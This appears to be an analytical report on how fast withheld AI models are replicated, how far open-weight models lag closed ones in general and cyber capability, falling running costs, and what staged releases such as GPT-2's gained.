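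Expertise was the next biggest obstacle, though money could partly make up for a lack of it. Cottier estimated that with $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022. With $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of training large language models could have done it, because the budget would have covered more mistakes.

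Google had plenty of both but took about 18 months to produce a better model, compared with DeepMind's seven. Cottier thinks this was because Google paid less attention to how much language models improve with size. Cottier ranks publicity as the factor that sped up the work most, ahead of donated computing and open-source training software. The GPT-3 paper attracted little public interest until users began posting demonstrations online about six weeks later. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a laboratory can speed up its rivals by showing off a model whose weights it withholds.

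Published details helped small teams more than large ones. Cottier estimates that access to GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI two months but Meta only two weeks.

### Which of Cottier's expectations held

Cottier was 70% confident that the leading developers would publish less on average. That looks right so far. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training method. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) confirmed that 81 models had been trained with more than 10²³ operations. They listed another 86 that might have been, but whose developers had disclosed too little to be sure.

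Cottier also expected other developers to keep responding with open models for at least five years. Four years later they are still doing so, although Chinese companies have largely taken over Meta's role.

Another forecast was that about 20 more developers would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. Rahman and colleagues counted 21 new models above the threshold in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Of the 81 models they counted in total, 38 had available weights. They counted models rather than developers, so this isn't a direct test, but the forecast doesn't look too high. Companies built 71 of the 81 without outside partners and universities built two, which fits Cottier's view that a replication needs a well-funded company.

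Cottier's expectation that future leading models would be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3 has proved less accurate. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and reported that it scored similarly to o1 in mathematics and programming.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion to everyone on 22 August, 138 days later.

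The researchers in Munich and Heidelberg had published the underlying method, latent diffusion, in December 2021, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen DALL-E 2. The method runs mostly on a compressed version of the image, which saves a lot of computing. The 138 days therefore mostly measure the time between the releases of two projects that were already under way, rather than the time needed to replicate DALL-E 2.

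Latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, was already competitive. On a common test of how closely generated images resemble real ones, where lower scores are better, DALL-E 2 scored 10.39 and the December 2021 latent diffusion model scored 12.63. Stable Diffusion was a later model trained on more data, so these scores don't directly compare it with DALL-E 2. Cost also helps explain why the wait was so much shorter than for GPT-3. Training Stable Diffusion took roughly 5 × 10²² operations, about a sixth as many as GPT-3, and newer chips made each operation cheaper.

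### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 more closely matches the definition of replication. It predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules they attach to. Google DeepMind published it in May 2024 but withheld the code and weights. After a backlash from academics, Google released it for non-commercial use that November, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). Researchers still have to request the weights.

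By then, others had nearly caught up. Baidu released HelixFold3 for non-commercial use in August 2024. By October, a San Francisco start-up allowed commercial use of the weights of its model, Chai-1, but had not released the training code. MIT followed on 20 November with Boltz-1, releasing the weights, training code and data under a licence that allows commercial use. The lag was about three, five or six months, depending on how open the replacement has to be.

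DeepMind had withheld AlphaFold 3's files, but the method and most of the data were public. Two graduate students led the work on Boltz-1, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) explain in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* that they began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the description published with its paper. They trained on public protein structures with the same cut-off date, and added about 270,000 predicted structures released by OpenFold, an earlier replication project. Training took about a quarter of the computing time AlphaFold 3 needed.

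Whether six months is the right figure depends on the task. Wohlwend and colleagues found that Boltz-1 was on a par with the best commercial models across a range of tests. But in *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, AlphaFold 3 was generally better than both Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting what antibodies and immune-cell receptors attach to.

Sources disagree about how Boltz-2, released in June 2025, compares with AlphaFold 3. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* calls it notably better on antibodies. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* puts it slightly behind overall, and EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, says it lags particularly on antibodies. It seems more likely than not that AlphaFold 3 kept its lead on antibodies for at least a year.

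ByteDance's Protenix-v1 may have ended AlphaFold 3's lead on antibodies. Intelligibberish's *ByteDance's Protenix-v1 Beats AlphaFold3* (2026) reports that it did better than AlphaFold 3 on them with a similar model size and the same training cut-off. The article isn't a very reliable source, because it also describes AlphaFold 3's code and weights as unreleased more than a year after Google released them. If the result holds up, others took nearly two years to catch up on antibodies.

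The first team to finish can also be much faster than a typical one. The OpenFold group, backed by several large drug companies, began its own version after May 2024, according to *Open source protein models*. OpenFold3 came out around the end of October 2025, almost a year after Boltz-1. The time to the first success tends to be shorter when more teams try, even if no team works any faster.

Each rebuild also makes the next one easier. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) thanks the AlphaFold, Protenix and OpenFold teams for releasing code and, in some cases, training data. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* now offers seven open models of this type, each from a different group.

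### How fast industrial secrets spread

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturing firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new one worked within about a year.

Even after rivals learn how a product works, they need time to copy it. Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981) and found that imitation took, on average, about 65% of the innovator's cost and 70% of the innovator's time. If a product took two years to develop, a rival who spent a year learning how it worked and then about 17 months copying it would be about 29 months behind.

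DALL-E 2 and AlphaFold 3 had open counterparts much sooner than that. Copying may also be cheaper in AI. By Rethink Priorities' figures, Meta spent only about 12% as much on computing for OPT-175B as OpenAI did for GPT-3, although the figure for OpenAI may be far too high. Mansfield's cost figures also include building factories and bringing the product to market, which a group that uploads a model can skip.

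Publication probably explains much of the difference in speed. Rivals can learn from a detailed paper in a day what the firms Mansfield studied took about a year to learn. As AI companies publish less, the routes Mansfield described, such as employees changing jobs and conversations with suppliers, should matter more. For example, several of GPT-3's developers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021.

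### What shortens the lag now

The cost of training the largest models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, according to Cottier and colleagues, which makes it harder to match the newest ones. Meanwhile, better methods have made any fixed level of performance cheaper to reach. DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model, published in March 2022, gave a formula for how well a language model predicts text:

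L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training takes about 6ND operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives an error of about 2.00 and takes 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens reaches the same error with 1.05 × 10²³ operations. Cottier used this formula to estimate that a GPT-3 equivalent needed a third of the original computing. The estimate is rough because two models with the same prediction error can differ on particular tasks.

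Mertens and Thompson (2026) also found that shared advances and companies' own techniques substantially reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Their data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News. Two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they used computing. At the frontier, the amount of computing power mattered more. It is therefore much easier for a follower to match last year's best model than this year's.

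Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, as Stanford did for Alpaca. For s1, a 2025 project, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned an open Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model. The result beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. This suggests that if a company withholds a model's weights but sells access to its answers, other developers can train their own models on those answers. It doesn't show that outsiders can cheaply rebuild a leading model from nothing, because s1 started from a model that Alibaba had already spent a great deal to train.

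AI agents that write research code are another likely cause of shorter lags. In *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, and the best agent earned 21% of the available credit. Agents have improved greatly since then, so that score is weak evidence of what they can do now.

Even if agents did all of the programming, a replicator would still have to pay for computing. If staff account for 29% to 49% of the cost of a large model, free labour would save at most about half of that cost, unless the agents also reduced the computing needed. They could save proportionally more time, especially for small teams like EleutherAI that are short of engineers. Agents should therefore help most with tools like AlphaFold 3, where the method is public and the computing is affordable.

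### The rebuilds that nobody attempted

GPT-3, DALL-E 2 and AlphaFold 3 were all famous, and many groups wanted their own versions. Lists of replications leave out withheld models that no one tried to copy, so they make the typical lag look too short.

Suppose laboratories withhold nine models. Others rebuild five of them, after 6, 8, 10, 12 and 24 months, and nobody has rebuilt the other four after three years. The median lag is 10 months for the five rebuilt models but 24 months for all nine. To calculate the second figure, a researcher needs a list of everything laboratories withheld in a given period, and must record the models nobody has rebuilt as "more than 36 months". Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner's industrial sample likewise included innovations that nobody had imitated, so they could report that about 60% of the patented innovations in it were imitated within four years.

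The lack of a known rebuild doesn't show that rebuilding would be hard, because there may have been no demand for it. Some rebuilds are secret, which makes lags look longer than they are. For example, outsiders would have recorded Gopher as unfinished for a year after DeepMind trained it.

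## When does a capability become widely available?

A withheld model's abilities can spread even if nobody rebuilds it, because a different model may do the same work. The relevant measure is then the capability lag, which is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones.

Counting derivatives can't replace this measure. Suppose the best open-weight model solves 40% of the problems on some test, and users publish a thousand lower-precision copies that each solve 39%. The derivative count rises by a thousand, but people can't solve any problem they couldn't solve before. If another laboratory then releases the weights of a model that solves 60%, people can solve more problems that day, even though the new model has no derivatives yet.

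Most users don't need their own copy of a model's weights, because a hosting company can load one set onto its servers and sell access to everyone. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's largest models are an extreme example of widely available models that many people use but few modify.

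### Four steps

A capability usually becomes widely available in four steps:

1. A closed model reaches some level of performance.
2. An open-weight model matches it.
3. The cost of running a model at that level falls.
4. People put it to use.

The steps can overlap, since an open-weight model may be cheap from the day it appears.

As with GPT-3, laboratories reach the first step before outsiders can see it. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026. If so, 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable. Published estimates of the capability lag start from a closed model's release, so a four-month lag could be about eight months when counted from the end of training.

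### The lag on general tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It plotted the best score in each group over time and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines. Statistical ties counted as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, was counted as catching up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

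Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. Replacing this generous rule with one that requires the open-weight model to score higher outright raises the lag to six months.

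The choice of rule changes the measured lag for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was released five months earlier. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on its release day. The generous rule treats it as level with Gemini 3 Pro if the two-point difference could be noise, which gives a shorter lag.

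The gap in points averaged 8 in early 2026, which fits the longer figure better. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. The apparent increase from three months to four is small compared with the effect of the rule, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

The newest general estimate is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and the publication of the open weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. On 3 December, 29 days later, it was still the best open-weight model, so the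 gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The lag is therefore shortest when measured on release day, and it grows until the next release. If a new open-weight leader arrived every 60 days, always 64 days behind, the lag would rise to 124 days just before each release and average 94 days.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test can change the answer by months, even for the same model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used another Artificial Analysis index and put DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind at its release. In Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, the first closed models above DeepSeek V3 seem to be o1-mini and o1-preview, which were only 3.5 months older. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind, a gap that starts on the day OpenAI released o1-preview. But on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues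 chose, R1 was still 12.1 points short, and open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up.

Public tests tend to overstate how good open-weight models are. Around the middle of 2026, these models' lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. If public questions leak into the training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. Even without a leak, developers can train on similar tasks, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do more of this. Some of the difference may instead come from how private tests are run. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score.

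The estimates also leave out closed models that outsiders can't test. Companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true lag behind the best existing model is probably longer than any of these figures.

Matching closed models on real work may be harder than matching them on tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. No model was reliably good enough. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks, but open-weight models struggled even with those. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it.

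It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models took about half as long in each new era to catch the first leading closed model. The time fell from 8.5 months in the second era to 4.8 in the third. But the 4.8-month figure is for catching Claude Opus 4.5, and catching GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, took 6 months. Three eras with somewhat subjective starting points are also weak evidence of a trend.

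Another approach is to compare the length of the tasks that open-weight and closed models can handle. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does this with data from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models complete tasks of different lengths. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla reports a lag of about 4.4 months, which is the time closed models take to improve by that factor (5.5 × log₂(1.74)). Open-weight models were improving faster, so they would need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' current level.

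If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but such extrapolations are risky. Dborin based the forecast in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* on the gap between the two groups' scores. On that date, the best open-weight model was still three months behind by Raschka's measure.

### Cyber skills

Capabilities that could cause harm need separate estimates, because a general score can hide a strength or a weakness. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in these skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

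AISI used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did relatively worse on this attack than on the short tasks. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or had trouble carrying out a long plan. Together with the general tests above, AISI's results give four different lags for one model.

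| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Coding and research agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The comparison appears to take the scores at face value, so the closest general figure is Epoch AI's strict six-month lag rather than its generous four-month one. Open-weight models may therefore be no further behind in hacking than in other skills.

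A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its July estimate whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

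AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic's model dates from June 2026 and Kimi's weights from November, so open weights apparently caught up with it in about five months.

### What it costs to run

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper. They multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, and then fitted this equation to models released over time:

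log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small gain in score can be hard to achieve. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. Among the models offering the best value, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, halving every four to five months. Gundlach and colleagues then restricted the data to open-weight models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a factor of about 3 a year due to better methods.

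Prices fell much faster for high performance than for low. On one science benchmark, they fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest. Mozilla reports that the cheapest model at GPT-4's level became about 60 times cheaper in 45 months, or only about 3 times cheaper each year. Prices can also rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek began charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much as before for its models' output.

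When an open-weight model matches a closed one, the price of a capability can fall sharply right away. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost per task of $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, the estimates were $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

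Being able to run a model at home is a stricter standard for wide availability than being able to rent one. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 from eight months earlier. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be somewhat longer.

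More recent figures suggest that models that run on small machines remain well behind. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best open-weight model scored 3 points below the leading closed model. The best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best for a single graphics card scored 23 points below.

### Efficiency also helps the leaders

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of more efficient AI training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies already ahead, can train a better model for the same money.

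Suppose a leading company spends $100 million on training and a university spends $1 million, and training becomes three times as efficient every year. After four years, the company's original model would cost about $1.2 million to train, so the university could nearly afford it. But the company's $100 million would now buy a model that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start, so the company could still afford 100 times as much training as the university.

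How much the company's lead matters in practice depends on the task. If an early model already does a task perfectly, a better model can't improve on it, and the university catches up fully. If attackers and defenders are competing, a small advantage could continue to matter.

Open weights change the access effect because only one organisation has to pay for training, and everyone else pays only to run the model. Wide availability therefore depends at first on a few well-funded developers that are willing to release weights. After that, lower running costs help everyone.

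The prices Gundlach and colleagues collected fit this pattern. A fixed level of performance became much cheaper, but the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Users could pay less for the same performance or as much as before for better performance.

### From available to used

A capable, affordable model has no effect until people build it into their work. In a survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, where production means real use rather than trials. The most common complaint was the cost of computing (27%), followed by security or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla promotes open-source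 AI, so it has an interest in blaming the tools rather than the models, but the answers support that view.

Some uses spread much sooner than others. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation work, where a business can choose a cheap model that is just good enough. Open-weight models held eight of the top ten places by volume of text in OpenRouter's August 2026 figures, which Mozilla reproduces.

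An expert team may be able to use a new capability long before an ordinary company does. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### A worked forecast

A forecaster might ask when ordinary companies' security teams will routinely use an open-weight model with the cyber skills of October 2026's best closed models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index. A long test of a company's network, using 100 million tokens, should cost less than $10 to count as affordable.

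| Step | Delay after the previous step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model reaches the level | complete by October 2026 | score of 171 |
| Open-weight model matches it | 4 to 10 months | measured cyber lags |
| A long run costs less than $10 | 0 to 12 months | measured prices |
| Companies use it routinely | 0 to 18 months | guess |

The range for an open-weight match covers AISI's estimates for 2025 and 2026. A rough check gives a similar answer. GLM-5.3 was 11 points short in October, and closed models had gained 14 points in the previous seven months, from GPT-5.4's 157 to 171. At that pace, open-weight models would need another five and a half months to close the gap.

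AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A matching model as cheap as DeepSeek's would meet the $10 target immediately. One that started at $46 would have to fall in price by a factor of 4.6, which would take 8 to 11 months if prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Adding up the shortest and longest delays gives 4 to 40 months, but all three steps are unlikely to be at the same extreme. A simple approximation adds the midpoints (7 + 6 + 9 = 22 months) and combines the half-widths as independent errors:

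√(3² + 6² + 9²) ≈ 11 months

The forecast is then 11 to 33 months after October 2026, or roughly September 2027 to July 2029. These dates are only as accurate as the ranges used to calculate them, and the errors in those ranges may be related. For example, a shortage of computing power could both keep prices high and discourage companies from using the model.

The largest source of error in this forecast is the last step, how long companies take to adopt the open-weight model. Knowing exactly when that model would match the closed ones would barely reduce the margin of error, leaving it at about 11 months. Knowing the adoption time would reduce it to about 7 months. Better surveys of how companies adopt new models would therefore improve the forecast more than another measurement of the capability lag.

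For a skilled attacker, who may not mind paying $46, the capability could count as widely available once an open-weight model matches it, which is forecast to happen between February and August 2027. The largest uncertainty would then be how well the tests represent real attacks, since AISI's July tests used networks without active defenders.

### Where family trees help

Lineage data are most useful for showing who has adapted a general model to a particular need. A high score on tests written mostly in English is little help to someone who speaks te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Māori people. Mozilla describes a broadcaster there that builds speech models for the language, which has almost no commercial market. It also describes a plant-disease model that runs on East African farmers' phones without a signal. If developers publish such models with accurate labels, lineage data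 can show which base model they used and how long after its release the adapted version appeared.

A researcher could also use release dates to measure availability for a particular group, for example by counting the days from a base model's release to its first fine-tune for Swahili or for reading X-rays. Derivatives are better evidence for this measure than for a general forecast, because the group often needs the adaptation for the model to be useful. The researcher would still have to test the models, since a language label doesn't show that a model works well in that language.

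Family trees are much less useful for predicting when open-weight models will reach a new level of capability. The next leader may be a laboratory's new base model, which would have no parent on the Hub and no derivatives yet. Trees also leave out people who get what they need by writing better instructions for an existing model, because they never make a derivative.

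## What does a staged release gain, and at what cost?

A lab worried about misuse can slow a model's spread by releasing it in stages. The delay gives others time to prepare, but it also keeps the model from people who would put it to good use. The best-documented example is still GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four steps during 2019.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the next nine months.

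| Release | Parameters | Credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found text from each version. OpenAI reported them when it released the largest model, which The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates to 5 November.

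In August, more than two months before OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt it and published the weights. They and their colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that this cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated. Neither student had worked on language models before, but their version predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran.

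They built on published work, adapting the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and reusing the text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. OpenAI had kept its training data private, so they followed the description in its paper and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a version but decided against it after talking to researchers.

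### What OpenAI learned between releases

OpenAI gave four outside research groups early access to the larger models. Cornell researchers found that people considered the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could produce fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology.

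OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, but no code for it and no actual cases, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute it to the media attention around the launch, so the warnings about GPT-2 may have drawn some of the interest in misuse that they were meant to guard against. They also caution that sophisticated groups, such as state-backed hackers, are much harder to observe.

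Detection of machine-written text improved, but not enough. OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate, and OpenAI thought a practical system would need 99.9% or more. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written. A detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds of text would catch 9,500 of them but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so only about one flag in six would be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flags would be correct.

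Most of these findings came from giving selected researchers early access, which OpenAI could have done without publishing the smaller versions. The public releases mainly added a chance to see whether anyone misused a weaker model.

It is also unclear whether evidence of harm would have changed the schedule. OpenAI said in August that it would release the largest model in a few months unless misuse or a partner's findings changed its mind, and it kept to that plan. Other developers had released larger language models in the meantime, but OpenAI said it continued the staged release to give the field a complete test case.

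### Three readings of the same episode

Gokaslan and colleagues thought the rebuild showed that the delay was pointless, because if two newcomers could do it, so could many others. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the rebuild as a security failure because a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have obtained the model before defenders were ready.

Both are right that a determined group could have rebuilt GPT-2. But the forum users OpenAI was watching were far from able to spend $50,000 training a model, and some of them could presumably have used a downloaded one. The evidence seems to support Solaiman and colleagues' conclusion that staging mainly affected people with low or moderate skills.

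Another possibility is that the model was never very dangerous. The lack of visible misuse can't settle this, because a successful delay would also have led to little visible misuse. The 774-million-parameter version is better evidence, because its text was almost as convincing as the largest model's and nobody reported a serious case of misuse in nearly three months of public access. That makes it somewhat more likely than not that an immediate release would have done little harm in 2019.

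### How much time a delay gains

Suppose a laboratory plans to withhold a model for D months, and that someone else will rebuild and publish it after τ months on average. In the simplest model, the chance of a rebuild is the same in every month, however long people have been trying. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is then e^(−t/τ). The model becomes public when the laboratory releases it or when someone else does, whichever comes first. Adding up e^(−t/τ) from the announcement to month D gives the expected time gained:

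G = τ(1 − e^(−D/τ))

Based on the lags in the previous sections, 6 and 24 months are reasonable values for τ. Others took about half a year to rebuild AlphaFold 3 and about two years to rebuild GPT-3.

| Planned delay | Gain if τ is 6 months | Gain if τ is 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 10.7 days | 10.9 days |
| 30 days | 28 days | 29 days |
| 9 months | 4.7 months | 7.5 months |
| 24 months | 5.9 months | 15.2 months |

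A short delay gains almost as much time as the delay itself, but longer delays bring diminishing returns because the expected gain can never exceed τ. If τ is 6 months, a withheld model has only a 22% chance of still being out of reach after 9 months, and waiting another 15 months adds just 1.2 months to the expected gain.

The weakest assumption is that rebuilds occur at a constant rate. Nobody can rebuild a large model in the first week unless they had already started, so early rebuilds are usually less likely than the formula implies. If every rebuild took exactly six months, a nine-month delay would gain six months rather than 4.7. GPT-2 was close to this case, with a rebuild in about the sixth month.

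Laboratories' choices also affect τ. A striking announcement can attract people who want to build their own version, and published code makes their work easier, so both can shorten τ. Holding back lengthens it if others do the same. Suppose five groups could each rebuild a model in 30 months on average, so the first would finish after an average of six. If four of the five agree not to publish, τ rises from 6 months to 30, and a nine-month delay gains 7.8 months instead of 4.7.

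Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that researchers shouldn't excuse a risky publication because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. The formula leaves this out because it treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed.

### What the formula leaves out

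People often have a partial substitute for a withheld model, but the formula assumes they have either that model or nothing. For someone who only wanted believable text, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 was nearly as good as the largest one, so once it was released in August, withholding the largest until November gained very little. A different model can also match the withheld model's capability without anyone rebuilding the original, and in that case the capability lag is a better guide than τ.

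A leak can also end a staged release's delay early. Stability AI at first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Sharing a model with more partners adds testers, but it also gives more people a chance to leak it.

A staged release delays legitimate users as long as it delays attackers. If a model would do a steady amount of good and harm each month, a longer delay prevents proportionally more of both, so a delay that prevents more good than harm will do so however long it lasts. The delay is worthwhile only if the model would do more harm than good in those months, or if people use the time to reduce the harm that comes later. Most of the disagreement about staged release is about the second condition.

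### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in the leading models and its wide availability. Toner thinks trying to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for good would fail, because a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper to reach. Nuclear controls would have the same problem if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch the large enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land.

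Toner would use the buffer to build defences. For hacking, that could mean training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the best models into security software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, it could mean screening orders for DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad vaccines. Toner isn't a specialist in either field and offers these only as illustrations. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise calls for more work on adaptation, as a complement to controls on what AI systems can do.

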